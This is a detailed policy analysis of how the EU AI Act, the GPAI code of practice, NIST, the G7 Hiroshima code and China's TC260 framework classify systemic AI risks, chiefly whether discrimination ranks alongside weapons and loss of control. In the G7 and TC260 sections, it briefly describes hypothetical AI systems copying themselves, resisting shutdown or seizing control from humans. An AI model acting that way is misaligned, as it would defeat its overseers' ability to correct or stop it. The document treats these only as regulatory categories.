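NIST does not appear to have published a revised *AI Risk Management Framework* by December 2026. In June, the agency wrote on the framework's page that it was revising version 1.0, and at the end of August it still described the new version as in progress. NIST also told users of the Playbook, a set of suggestions that accompanies the framework, that the Playbook would not be updated until the framework was finished. Neither ExecutiveGov's October summary of NIST's other recent AI work nor MeriTalk's November account of the agency's plans mentions a completed revision. The 2023 text was therefore very probably still current, more than sixteen months after the White House asked for changes.

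The Generative AI Profile was also still in place in June 2026. NIST had updated its publication record in April without withdrawing it, and still offered it as a way to identify the risks of generative AI. The entries on bias, environmental impacts and information integrity had not changed since July 2024. In April 2026 NIST also announced plans for another AI RMF profile, on trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure, so it was still building on the framework while revising it.

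## How does the EU AI Act define systemic risk to cover both rights and safety?

A company that follows NIST's profile ranks the risks for itself. Developers of the most capable models have less freedom in the EU, where the AI Act of 2024 requires them to assess and reduce "systemic risks". The Act's definition of the term covers both safety and fundamental rights, but it also sets a condition that discrimination may not meet. The drafters of the EU code and their critics disagree about how strictly to read that condition.

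### The definition, clause by clause

The European Commission's *Article 3* is an online copy of the Act's definitions. Under Article 3(65), a systemic risk has to meet three conditions:

1. It is "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". Article 3(64) defines these as capabilities that match or exceed the ones recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models.
2. It has a significant impact on the EU market. The cause can be the models' reach, or harm that is "actual or reasonably foreseeable" to any of five interests: fundamental rights, public health, public security, safety, and society as a whole.
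3. It can spread "at scale across the value chain", which runs from the model's developer, through companies that build products on the model, to the firms and people who use them.

Discrimination and weapons both fit the second condition because a risk needs to affect only one of the five interests, and non-discrimination is a fundamental right in EU law. Loss of control fits because the definition includes "foreseeable" harm, which people can reasonably expect but which has not happened yet. NIST, by contrast, left out risks without existing evidence.

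The definition refers to the EU market because the Act regulates products sold in the EU, and this reference may make little practical difference. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025), a work of legal scholarship, splits the definition into three elements but requires only that a risk be "significant along some dimension", such as rights or health.

### Which models the rules cover

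The duties apply only to general-purpose models "with systemic risk". Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model gets this status if it has high-impact capabilities, which benchmarks and other technical tools can establish, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as multiplications. CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, puts GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in this category.

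Training compute is a rough measure of a model's capabilities, so a provider (the Act's term for a company that develops a model or system and puts it on the market) can contest the presumption. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains that the provider must show from the model's capabilities that the model presents no systemic risk. Article 51 seems to make capabilities enough for a model to be classified as having systemic risk, but *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* argues that the model must also present a risk that meets the full definition.

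The systemic-risk rules can also miss a dangerous model, because they apply only to general-purpose ones. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) examines a model that works with proteins instead of ordinary text. The paper finds the Act ambiguous about whether biological models count as general-purpose, though it argues that ESM3 meets many of the criteria for systemic risk. If a court decided that they don't count, a biological design tool could stay outside the rules however much it helped with weapons.

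### What the providers must do

The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, from a copy of the Act that the non-profit keeps online, has four duties for these providers:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, to find and reduce systemic risks;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level that may come from developing, selling or using the model;
- track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay;
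- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyber attack.

The first two duties depend directly on the definition of systemic risk. If discrimination is not a systemic risk, this article does not require a provider to test for it.

A provider might have to report discrimination that it never had to look for, because Article 3(49) counts a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights as a serious incident, alongside deaths and damage to critical infrastructure. However, the article refers to incidents involving an AI *system*, such as a hiring tool, so it does little to settle which risks of a *model* are systemic.

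Providers may use a code of practice to show that they comply until a harmonised standard (an official European technical standard) replaces it. Article 55 uses the phrase "presumption of conformity" only for harmonised standards, although CSET applies it to the code. A provider that uses neither must show the Commission in some other way that it complies.

### The examples in Recital 110

Recital 110 of the Act gives examples of systemic risk that are as mixed as NIST's list. Recitals are introductory paragraphs that explain the Act's purpose. They are not binding, but courts use them to interpret the articles. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* reports that Recital 110 lists CBRN risks, including lower barriers to developing weapons. *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), from the Brussels office of the Center for Democracy and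 Technology (CDT), a digital-rights group, points to the recital's examples of harmful bias, discrimination and loss of privacy. The recital also lists loss of control.

In its summary for providers, the European Commission likewise groups risks to fundamental rights and safety with loss of control over the model, without ranking them.

### The narrow reading

On the narrow reading, a risk counts as systemic only if it arises from what the most advanced models can do. The chairs and vice-chairs who led the drafting of the code's *Safety & Security Chapter* took this view in the statement they published with it. They called the link to the most advanced capabilities the "core component" of the definition.

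They also used it to judge how many companies the rules should cover. They had drafted the chapter for about 5 to 15 providers and warned that hundreds of models might pass 10^25 FLOP within a few years. They asked the Commission to update the threshold and to state, in its enforcement priorities, that the duties apply only to risks specific to the frontier of capabilities, which suggests they did not think the law had settled the question. The threshold was still 10^25 in the version of Article 51 that took effect in July 2026.

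The main argument for the narrow reading is that the word "specific" must add a requirement. If any serious harm from a powerful model were enough, the first condition would add nothing to the other two. A popular model that gave bad tax advice might then present a systemic risk.

### The broad reading

CDT argues for looking at how far a model's effects spread, whether or not the harm comes from a new ability. Its best evidence is Recital 110, which gives bias as an example of a systemic risk. That would be odd if bias could never be one. A defender of the narrow reading can reply that the recital reports concerns that international bodies had raised, and that an example still has to pass the test in Article 3(65), but this reply would also apply to weapons.

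CDT's other arguments vary in strength:

- Recital 111 calls for thresholds that are strong predictors of systemic risk, so CDT thinks that passing the threshold should be enough. But a threshold can show that a model probably presents some systemic risk without showing that all its risks are systemic.
- The Act treats systemic risk as growing with a model's reach as well as its capabilities. This helps with the condition on market impact, but it leaves the link to capabilities in place.
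- The 2025 International AI Safety Report classed privacy and environmental risks as systemic. This is weak support, since that report used the word for broad effects on society, not in the Act's sense.
- Research on dialect found that larger models can be more prejudiced against speakers of African-American English, even though they understand the dialect better. This is the most useful point for CDT, because it would link bias to capability and so might satisfy the narrow reading too.

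### Testing both on a hiring model

Suppose hundreds of employers use hiring tools built on one advanced language model that ranks women below equally qualified men. The table compares this case with one in which a model helps a novice make a biological weapon.

| Condition in Article 3(65) | Unequal ranking of applicants | Help with a biological weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Specific to high-impact capabilities | Disputed, since weaker models can do the same | Met, if only the most advanced models give useful help |
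| Significant impact | Met, through fundamental rights | Met, through public health and security |
| Can spread at scale | Met, if many tools use the model | Met, if many people can get access to it |

On the broad reading, ranking women lower is a systemic risk because of the number of employers and applicants involved, so the developer has to assess it. On the narrow reading, the developer can skip that assessment by saying that a much older model would also have ranked women lower.

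Even so, the narrow reading does not exclude every case of bias. The developer would find it harder to argue that unfairness is excluded if tests showed that it grew as the model improved, as in the dialect research. The same is true if only an advanced model could run the whole hiring process, including interviews, because its new abilities would then expose applicants to the harm.

If "specific to" means "found only in", the narrow reading could also exclude weapons risks. Article 3(64) measures capabilities against the most advanced models, so the threshold rises as those models improve. Once ordinary models could give the same help with a weapon, the risk would no longer be specific to the most advanced models, and the definition would stop covering it just as it became more widespread. A sensible narrow reading therefore has to cover risks that advanced capabilities make substantially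 worse, which could include some forms of bias.

The Commission has not clearly chosen between the readings. Its July 2025 guidelines, reproduced in PPC Land (2025), describe systemic risks as specific to the most advanced *models*, whereas Article 3(65) refers to *capabilities*. This wording slightly favors CDT's reading, since a model's wide use is a fact about the model. But the sentence is a brief summary of the law, and the guidelines do not bind the EU's Court of Justice, which has final authority on what the Act means.

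### The other route for discrimination

The code's drafters justified leaving bias out of the mandatory risks partly by pointing to other legal rules, above all the Act's own rules for high-risk systems. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) explains that a system is high-risk mainly because of its intended use, in fields such as employment, education and law enforcement, whereas systemic risk is about general-purpose models. According to a recital quoted in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026), a model becomes a system only when someone adds other components, such as a user interface. In the example above, the hiring tool is a system and the language model inside it is not.

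The hiring tool would almost certainly be high-risk. In the European Commission's *Employment*, a page of worked examples, a tool that ranks candidates for recruiters is high-risk even if the recruiters can overrule it. The Commission says such a tool could rank candidates of a certain gender, or with disabilities, lower. Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) still described the Commission's guidance on classification as a draft in November 2026.

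Once the rules apply, employers will have to tell workers about the system, provide human oversight, keep logs and monitor for discriminatory effects, according to the National Law Review's *EU Nears Approval of Agreement to Delay Rules for AI Use* (2026). Companies that sell the tools will have to manage risks to fundamental rights and check their data for bias.

CDT sees several gaps in this protection. These duties do not apply to a system outside the high-risk categories, even if it uses the same biased model. For example, the Commission says a tool that helps candidates tailor their CVs is not high-risk, so the high-risk rules would not help women if it gave them worse advice than men.

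Another gap is that a tool's maker has to deal only with risks it can reasonably reduce through the tool's design or by providing information, and it may be unable to fix a bias in a model it bought. The model's developer would have to check data for bias only if it also provided the high-risk system.

The gap is smaller when one company makes both the model and the system built on it. Since July 2026, the AI Office has had sole responsibility for overseeing systems that a provider builds on its own general-purpose model, according to the CADE Project's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026).

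### What the postponement changes

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law amending the Act, entered into force six days earlier and postponed them. Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including hiring tools, and 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that EU safety law already regulates.

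The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. When the drafters finished the code that July, they could expect the hiring rules to follow a year after those duties. The gap is now 28 months, which they could not have planned for because the Commission proposed the delay only in November 2025 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026).

Under the amended Article 111, reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, the Act covers a high-risk system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after the rules start to apply. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the Act, told Soares (2026), in *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, that a hiring system marketed before December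 2027 "may remain outside the AI Act indefinitely". Replacing the language model inside a tool might count as a significant change, but the article does not settle this. Providers of older general-purpose models get no such exemption and must comply by August 2027.

The delay does not alter Article 3(65), so it gives no direct support to the broad reading. It does weaken the practical case for leaving bias to the high-risk rules, because employers and tool makers do not have to follow them until December 2027. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticises the delay from the opposite direction, arguing that the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding and that the omnibus only postponed the problem.

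EU equality law still prohibits employers from discriminating by sex in hiring, with or without AI. The omnibus also makes such discrimination easier to detect. According to Mondaq, any provider or deployer of an AI system may now process sensitive personal data where strictly necessary to find and correct bias. Previously, only providers of high-risk systems could do so. Companies that prefer not to look for bias do not have to use this permission.

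## What happened to discrimination in the EU code of practice?

The first two drafts of the EU code of practice listed discrimination as a mandatory risk, and the third took it off the mandatory list. In the final text of July 2025, it is one example in a list that companies draw on when they look for further risks.

The AI Office chose thirteen independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs to lead the drafting. Nine of them wrote the part on systemic risk, under Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake. According to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), hundreds of people from industry, universities and civil society took part. The drafters received 427 submissions in an opening consultation, 354 on the first draft and 336 on the second.

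| Version | Risks every signatory must assess | Place of discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Cyber offence, CBRN, loss of control, automated AI research, persuasion and manipulation, large-scale discrimination | Mandatory |
| Second draft, December 2024 | Cyber offence, CBRN, harmful manipulation, large-scale illegal discrimination, loss of human oversight | Mandatory, with a more precise definition |
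| Third draft, March 2025 | Cyber offence, CBRN, harmful manipulation, loss of control | On a separate list of risks to consider |
| Final text, July 2025 | CBRN, loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation | An example to draw on when looking for other systemic risks |

### Two drafts with discrimination on the list

The AI Office published the first draft on 14 November 2024, according to *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, a summary by the Washington think tank CSIS. The drafters gave discrimination a single line, about the same as loss of control. They also asked readers which criteria should decide whether a risk is systemic, so they did not consider their list of six risks settled.

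Five weeks later, the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* had a fuller entry, covering large-scale illegal discrimination that results from a model's "propensities", meaning its tendencies rather than its abilities. One example was the wide use of models in automated systems that make important decisions about people. Another was a model passing its discriminatory patterns on to the many products built on it.

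The drafters excluded lawful expression and deliberate misuse from the discrimination entry. It would have covered a model that marked down older applicants on its own, but not an employer who told a model to reject them.

Risks on this list came with duties for companies. For each risk it identified, a company would have had to describe a level it considered unacceptable, if possible on a scale that other signatories also used, and justify where it drew the line. For discrimination, it would have had to write down how much unfairness was too much. NIST did not ask for this in its profile.

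The second draft also contains the drafters' fullest account of how they chose the risks. They began with the Act's definition. Then they considered whether the harm arrives quickly, sets off further harm, is hard to reverse, or can come from a small group. Finally, they considered whether major international documents recognise the risk, whether a model's developer can assess it, and whether anyone has already shown how to do so.

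Discrimination does well on the practical criteria, since the G7's Hiroshima code, one of the documents the drafters named, includes it, and NIST had already suggested standard fairness metrics. It does worse on the criteria of speed and harm caused by small groups, which fit a terrorist attack much better than a biased hiring market. An unfair shortlisting tool does its damage gradually and needs no attacker.

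The AI Office added a note to the second draft saying that the list of risks the experts were drafting might belong in the office's own guidelines instead. Its reason was that the Act's definition of systemic risk applies to every provider, including those that do not sign the code.

### Why the drafters took it off

The third draft appeared on 11 March 2025, according to CADE's *EU Releases Third Draft of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The drafters moved discrimination to an appendix headed "Other types of risks for potential consideration in the selection of systemic risks", which also listed privacy, child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images. According to CDT, a provider had to consider these risks where they were reasonably foreseeable, and to select one for full assessment only if it was specific to high-impact capabilities.

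The drafters wrote that these risks were "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws". The laws they named were the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, and the Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest technology companies.

Sixteen organisations and individuals, among them the 5Rights Foundation, the Ada Lovelace Institute, ARTICLE 19 and CDT's Brussels office, protested in a joint letter to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible. In *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), they answered three further arguments for the change:

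- Compliance should be as easy as possible, so the code should build on safety frameworks that many companies already use.
- Risks to fundamental rights arise more clearly in finished systems than in models, so the makers of those systems can deal with them better.
- Systemic risks must result from high-impact capabilities.

In reply to the first argument, the letter writers said that all but one of the industry frameworks the chairs had cited made no meaningful attempt to address human rights. Google's and Meta's, for example, left out bias. Building on these frameworks would bring their gaps into the code. CSET later judged that the final safety chapter went far beyond industry practice. That is compatible with the complaint, because the drafters could demand a much stricter procedure than companies had been following and still apply it to the subjects those companies had already picked.

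The second argument is stronger. A preference for male names is harmless when a model writes limericks but does a lot of damage when it sorts job applications, and the model's developer may not know how customers will use it. But a customer who finds the bias often cannot retrain the model. Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, compared models to car engines, which regulators check once instead of certifying every vehicle that contains them. The analogy supports testing the model, but cars still need inspection after their engines pass, and the letter writers also wanted duties for both models and their applications. They argued that a provider must assess its own systemic risks whatever duties the law gives others.

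The third argument is the narrow reading of Article 3(65). On this point, the letter writers relied on the people who had negotiated the Act. On 25 March 2025, representatives of the co-legislators, including Parliament's rapporteur and the Spanish presidency of the Council, sent Virkkunen their own letter, expressing "great concern", according to the regulatory news service MLex. In the passage the civil-society groups quote, the legislators say that systemic risks are significant because of their reach or their foreseeable effects.

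This helps less than it seems to, because the legislators were restating the definition's second condition, while the drafters had relied on the first, the link to high-impact capabilities. Negotiators' later statements also do not change a law's text. Still, if the people who wrote the definition thought it covered fundamental rights without further narrowing, the drafters could hardly claim the narrow reading was obvious.

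### Whether other laws fill the gap

CDT reviewed the laws the drafters had named. The Digital Services Act requires only platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess risks to fundamental rights. A company that sells access to a model but runs no such service does not have this duty. The Digital Markets Act applies only to designated "gatekeepers" and does not require them to assess risks to fundamental rights. The GDPR can apply to a model trained on personal data, but European data-protection authorities decide case by case whether it does.

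CDT is persuasive on all three points, at least for the hiring model in the previous section. Equality law, the most important law in that case, was not among the examples in the drafters' explanation, and it does not require the model's developer to test anything.

CDT also pointed out that under the third draft, a provider had to document how it had looked for biases in its training data but did not have to show this to the companies that build products on its model. Those companies would therefore have had to find and fix any bias without knowing what the provider had already checked.

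Moving discrimination to the appendix had two further effects. For each mandatory risk, the provider had to define an unacceptable level and a process for deciding not to release the model, but these rules applied to a risk in the appendix only if the provider selected it. Providers also had to bring in independent assessors before release, but the assessors only had to examine the risks that the provider had identified.

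### What companies wanted

Some in industry thought the mandatory list was still too long. Hugging Face, which hosts openly available models, published *EU AI Act* (2025) within days of the third draft. The company accepted cyber offence on the mandatory list, since developers could measure the danger and write plausible scenarios for it. It wanted CBRN, harmful manipulation and loss of control moved to the list of risks to consider, at least until the next review of the code.

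Hugging Face mainly argued that developers cannot show they have been careful enough about a risk when scientists do not agree on how to measure it. A large company can still produce results that look relevant, but a small team that relies on published methods has none to use. Hugging Face also cited research that found no immediate biological risk from current models, and described loss of control as closer to science fiction than to a plausible hazard.

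The second half of that case has become less convincing since the companies added safeguards against biological misuse and the US issued guidance on control incidents. The point about proof is stronger. If the drafters had applied it consistently, it would have favoured including discrimination, since anyone can test for it by sending a model two CVs that differ only in the name and comparing the scores.

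Another industry submission, *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, on file in the German parliament's lobby register, objected that some provisions would use up "finite risk management resources" without clear added value. The complaint was about the draft in general and did not single out discrimination.

### What the drafters changed in the final text

The third draft committed companies to "selecting" systemic risks, but the final European Commission text commits them to "identifying" them. Companies must now compile a list from the code's five broad types of risk, and the examples that they "will draw upon" include non-discrimination, privacy and both kinds of abusive image. This partly addresses the civil-society groups' complaint that the third draft let companies choose risks instead of investigating them. The chairs did not say that they made the change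 for this reason.

Changes to the criteria for systemic risk in Appendix 1.2 weakened the case for including discrimination. In the second draft, the link to high-impact capabilities came first in a list of "considerations" that also included practical ones. In the final version, it is one of three "essential characteristics", taken directly from Article 3(65). The appendix no longer includes the practical considerations, which discrimination had met most easily.

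Appendix 1.3 sorts possible sources of systemic risk into what a model can do, what it tends to do, and the circumstances in which people use it. It lists discriminatory bias as a tendency, alongside hallucination and unreliability. This is a sensible description of bias, but it fits poorly with a test that depends on capabilities. Discrimination could still qualify, because the list of capabilities includes any that "could cause the persistent and serious infringement of fundamental rights". A company could use that entry for a model whose new abilities let employers delegate all of their hiring to it.

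One of the four specified systemic risks in Appendix 1.4, harmful manipulation, touches on unequal treatment, since the drafters mention exploitation based on protected characteristics such as religion or disability. A model that tailors scams to disabled people could therefore fall under a mandatory risk if it did so on a large scale, but a model that ranks disabled job applicants lower would not.

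### Two risks go through the same procedure

Suppose a signatory is about to release the hiring model from the previous section, and the model might also help a novice make a biological weapon.

Measure 2.1 requires the company to identify its systemic risks. The company must always include four specified risks, one of which is the weapons risk. Discrimination is not one of the four, so it is considered only if the company lists it as a candidate, and the company then checks each candidate against Appendix 1.2.

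A company first considers the essential characteristics, and the result depends on how strictly it reads the link to advanced capabilities. It then considers six "contributing" characteristics. The table shows how a company might assess the two risks, although another could reasonably disagree with some entries.

| Contributing characteristic | Unequal ranking of applicants | Help with a biological weapon |
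|---|---|---|
| Grows with the model's capabilities | Perhaps, as the research on dialect suggests | Yes |
| Grows with the model's reach | Yes | To some extent, though one user could be enough |
| Can happen faster than people can respond | No, it builds up over months | Yes |
| Can set off other systemic risks or a chain reaction | Possibly, if many tools copy the pattern | Yes, if an outbreak spreads |
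| Is hard to reverse | In part, since employers can fix the tool but not return lost years of pay | Yes |
| A few people or events can cause disproportionate harm | In part, since one model can serve many employers | Yes |

The code does not specify how many of these a risk needs. Companies should resolve doubts about the appendix in good faith, considering the probability and severity of the harm. A company that wanted to leave out discrimination could do so at this step.

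If a provider keeps discrimination on its list of systemic risks, Measure 2.2 requires it to develop scenarios for both discrimination and biological weapons. In the discrimination scenario, three hundred employers could use hiring tools built on the same model, and a woman could apply to forty of them without being shortlisted. In the weapons scenario, a person with little training could ask the model why a culture keeps dying, fix the problem and produce enough of a pathogen to release.

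Commitment 3 covers analysis, and its five measures are the same for both risks. For the hiring risk, the company could collect complaints and court cases, interview applicants, and run the model on thousands of pairs of CVs that differ only in the name. For the weapons risk, it could consult biologists, run an uplift study, and use stand-in tests where the real material is classified.

In an invented case, hiring tools built on a company's model sort applications from a million women a year and shortlist 27% of them, against 30% of equally qualified men. The gap amounts to about 30,000 missed places on shortlists a year, and the company can be fairly confident of that figure. Its estimate of the risk of a biological attack would depend on guesses about how many people would try, how much the model would help and how often they would succeed. The code lets the company report the hiring estimate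 in numbers and the attack estimate in words.

After release, the company must also give independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards against the risk they are studying. This access is required only for the risks the company has identified, so if it dropped discrimination at the first step, it would not have to offer access for research on bias.

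Measure 4.1 also treats discrimination and the weapons risk differently. For the weapons risk, the company must define measurable tiers of capability. For example, one tier might be "helps a novice reproduce a known agent" and a higher one "helps an expert design a new one". In its safety framework, the company must also estimate when a future model will pass the highest tier its models have reached so far.

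Tiers suit discrimination badly because a model does not become unfair by gaining an ability, and a slightly biased model may do more harm than a very biased one if more employers use it. If tiers are unsuitable and the risk is not one of the specified four, the code lets the company use other criteria, such as a maximum gap of one percentage point between the shortlisting rates of equally qualified men and women. The company must also judge whether its "overall" systemic risk is acceptable, but the measure gives no method for combining the risk of unfair hiring with the risk of an epidemic.

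Measure 4.2 then applies to both in the same way, and the company may not proceed while it finds an identified risk unacceptable. A gap of three points would be unacceptable under the invented limit of one point, so the company could not release the model until it had closed it. Discrimination could therefore stop a release under the final code, but only if the company had first decided that it was a systemic risk.

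### Who signed, and what the public can see

By August 2025 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and some smaller companies had signed the whole code. xAI signed only the safety chapter and not the transparency chapter, which deals with documenting bias in training data. Meta declined to sign any of the code, so it must find another way to show that its most capable models comply with the Act.

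Outsiders will struggle to find out whether a signatory has treated discrimination as a systemic risk. A company must give the AI Office its complete framework within five business days of approving it. The public gets at most a summary of the framework and of the report on each model, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. The measure on publication does not mention risks that a company considered and rejected.

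The material that companies start from focuses on risks other than discrimination. Examples include the industry frameworks that the civil-society groups criticised and a template by METR (2025), a non-profit that tests AI models. METR based the template mainly on the code's safety chapter and wrote it for a developer that wants to address "potential catastrophic risks". A company that copied it would begin with weapons and loss of control, though companies can add to the template and METR does not present it as ideal.

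### Enforcement and review

The Commission could not enforce the duties for general-purpose models until 2 August 2026, a year after they took effect. It can now demand documents and information from a provider, test a model itself, and require the provider to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. Under the Act it can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

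These powers matter for discrimination because signing the code does not prove that a company has complied with the Act. In the third draft, signatories acknowledged that following the code was not conclusive evidence of compliance, and that gaps in the code did not release them from their duty to assess systemic risks. In the final chapter, they agree to record the key decisions in their risk assessments and to show the record to the AI Office on request. The office could therefore ask a company why it left discrimination out of its assessment.

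The AI Office could also act earlier, while companies are compiling their candidate risks under Measure 2.1. At that stage, companies must take account of relevant information from the office or from the Act's scientific panel. If the office issued a notice that bias in hiring models is a serious concern, every signatory would have to consider it, even with no change to the code. A company could still conclude that the risk is not systemic.

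The chairs instead wanted the Commission to limit enforcement to risks specific to the frontier of capabilities, which would leave out most discrimination. They also doubted that the AI Office had enough staff. They called for 100 people in its AI safety unit and 200 for the Act as a whole, and warned that nobody there had time to follow developments at the frontier. An office that short of staff is unlikely to start with discrimination, which the drafters chose to leave optional.

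The topics of the signatories' meetings with the Commission fit this expectation. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* reports that participants at the third meeting of the Commission's Signatory Taskforce discussed how to forecast when models will reach more dangerous levels of capability, and how to handle harmful manipulation, which is one of the four specified risks. Companies need forecasts only for risks that have tiers, and discrimination may not have them.

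The list itself could next change in a review of the code. The chairs recommended regular reviews, such as every two years, with emergency updates only in very rare cases. Two years from publication would be July 2027, five months before the Act's rules for hiring systems are due to apply, so the reviewers would have no record of how well those rules protect applicants. If they did put discrimination back among the mandatory risks, companies would probably have to sign the new version before it bound them, since signatories would need to sign any update, according to the third draft.

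## How do the G7, China and the International AI Safety Report arrange the same risks?

The EU drafters did part of the ranking themselves by making four risks mandatory. The G7 governments, China's TC260 committee and the International AI Safety Report covered many of the same risks, but none of them made a core set mandatory. They also put bias, weapons and loss of control under different headings, which affects who has to deal with each risk and how.

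### The Hiroshima code's seven risks

The Hiroshima Process code consists of eleven actions for organisations that develop advanced AI. Under the first, they test their systems before and after release and "devote attention", as appropriate, to seven risks. In the order the G7 chose, these are:

- CBRN, including ways in which AI could make weapons easier to develop for groups other than states;
- offensive cyber capabilities;
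- risks to health and safety, for example from systems that control physical equipment;
- models that copy themselves or train other models;
- risks to society, individuals and communities, such as harmful bias, discrimination and breaches of privacy law;
- threats to democratic values and human rights, including disinformation;
- an event that sets off a chain reaction and harms a whole city, community or field of activity.

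The G7 never used the term "loss of control". Self-replication comes closest, since operators would struggle to shut down a model that had copied itself to other computers. But a model could resist shutdown without copying itself, and a company could use one model to train another under close supervision. The United States, a G7 member, agreed to the self-replication entry nine months before NIST published a profile that had no equivalent.

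The G7 does not rank the seven risks. It asks organisations to address them, "in particular systemic risks", but does not define the term. Weapons would come before bias if the term means the chain reaction in the last entry, but bias could also qualify if it means any harm that affects a whole society.

According to the introduction to the code, organisations should not develop or deploy systems in ways that facilitate terrorism, are particularly harmful to individuals or communities, or pose substantial risks to safety, security and human rights. A model that helped terrorists build a weapon would clearly breach this limit, and a model that systematically rejected disabled job applicants might. The G7 left "substantial" undefined, so companies have to judge the less obvious cases themselves.

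Although CBRN comes first on the list, bias gets more attention in the rest of the code. Companies that follow the code publish a report on each significant new release, and these reports should discuss harmful bias and discrimination. The companies also manage their training data to reduce bias and prioritize research on avoiding it. CBRN is not named after the first action, though a company could include its weapons tests among the safety evaluations in its reports.

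### The form companies fill in

The code is voluntary, so the G7 wanted a way to see whether companies were following it. In 2024, under Italy's presidency, G7 members asked the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, to develop one. The OECD's questionnaire launched in February 2025 and drew 25 reports in its first round, according to the *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*.

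In what appears to be the original form, the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, companies begin by explaining how they define and classify risks. They therefore supply the categories themselves, even though the G7 had already listed seven risks. Later questions ask:

- how the company reduces harmful bias when it collects data and trains models;
- whether its public documents assess bias and discrimination;
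- how it supports research on bias and fairness.

None of the questions mentions CBRN or self-replication. The cybersecurity questions cover how a company protects its own systems, including its model weights (the numbers a model learns in training), not whether a model could help an attacker. A company could therefore answer every question without mentioning weapons, but it would have to discuss bias.

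This is roughly the reverse of the EU code, where weapons are mandatory and discrimination is optional. However, companies use the OECD form only to describe what they do, so a company could complete it by reporting that it does very little about bias. Each company also confirms the accuracy of its own answers.

The OECD has since opened version 2.0 to companies that deploy AI systems or provide them to others. This could bring in more evidence on discrimination, because an employer using a hiring tool can see how it treats real applicants, and the model's developer often cannot.

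### China's first framework lists bias twice

Version 1.0 of TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework divides its 26 risks into "inherent" risks, which come from the technology, and risks that arise when people apply it. Bias appears in both groups. The inherent risk is that developers' prejudices or poor data lead to discriminatory output about ethnicity, religion, nationality or region. The application risk is that people use AI to discriminate, for example by profiling groups by social or economic status and treating them differently.

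This distinction is useful because the two problems need different solutions. If a hiring tool ranks women lower because of its training data, the developer can correct the data or the model. If a lender deliberately uses an accurate model to charge poorer districts more, better data will not help.

TC260 put weapons under "real-world risks", alongside ordinary crime and failures in sectors such as finance and transport. It warned that AI could greatly reduce the skill that non-experts need to design, make, acquire and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. The list omits radiological weapons, the R in CBRN, and adds missiles.

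The September 2024 version of TC260's framework puts loss of control under "ethical risks", the same heading as discrimination by users. It describes a future AI that copies itself, becomes self-aware and tries to "seize control from humans", a scenario that NIST had excluded as speculative two months earlier.

A table at the end of the framework matches each risk with countermeasures:

| Risk | Technical countermeasures in version 1.0 |
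|---|---|
| Bias as a flaw | Secure development standards that remove as many discriminatory tendencies as possible |
| Discrimination by users | Filtering training data and checking output for unequal treatment, including by gender, age and health |
| Weapons | Removing features that people might abuse, and tracing who ultimately uses a system and for what |
| Loss of control | Emergency controls for AI in key sectors, such as government and critical infrastructure |

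The measures fit the risk least well for loss of control. Emergency controls at a power station would help if its AI system failed, but they would do little about a model that had copied itself elsewhere. In the main text, TC260 also suggests keeping sensitive weapons data out of training. The table lists this under data risks, so a company that looked only at the weapons row would miss it.

The guidelines for developers call for assessing models for bias and running regular safety tests, but do not mention tests for weapons capabilities.

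TC260 did not rank the 26 risks. It proposed grading AI systems by their features, functions and uses, and registering those that passed a threshold of computing and reasoning capacity or served particular industries. A powerful general model could therefore have to register because of its capacity, and a modest hiring tool because of the industry it served.

### Version 2.0 adds grades

In September 2025 TC260 added a category for "derivative" risks, meaning AI's wider effects on society and the environment. *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, by SESEC, a project that posts a European standards expert to China, lists job losses, pressure on energy supplies and the amplification of bias among them. *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025), an article in the state newspaper China Daily, also discusses the possibility of AI "vying with humanity for control" under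 this category. So society-wide bias and loss of control still seem to share a category, while weapons remain among the real-world threats.

One of the risks in version 2.0 is the loss of control "over knowledge and capabilities" of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, as Sheehan and Singer quote it. Here, "loss of control" refers to people getting weapons knowledge from a model, not to the model escaping human direction. Jiang explains that training data may include the basics of such weapons, and that some systems can also look up further information.

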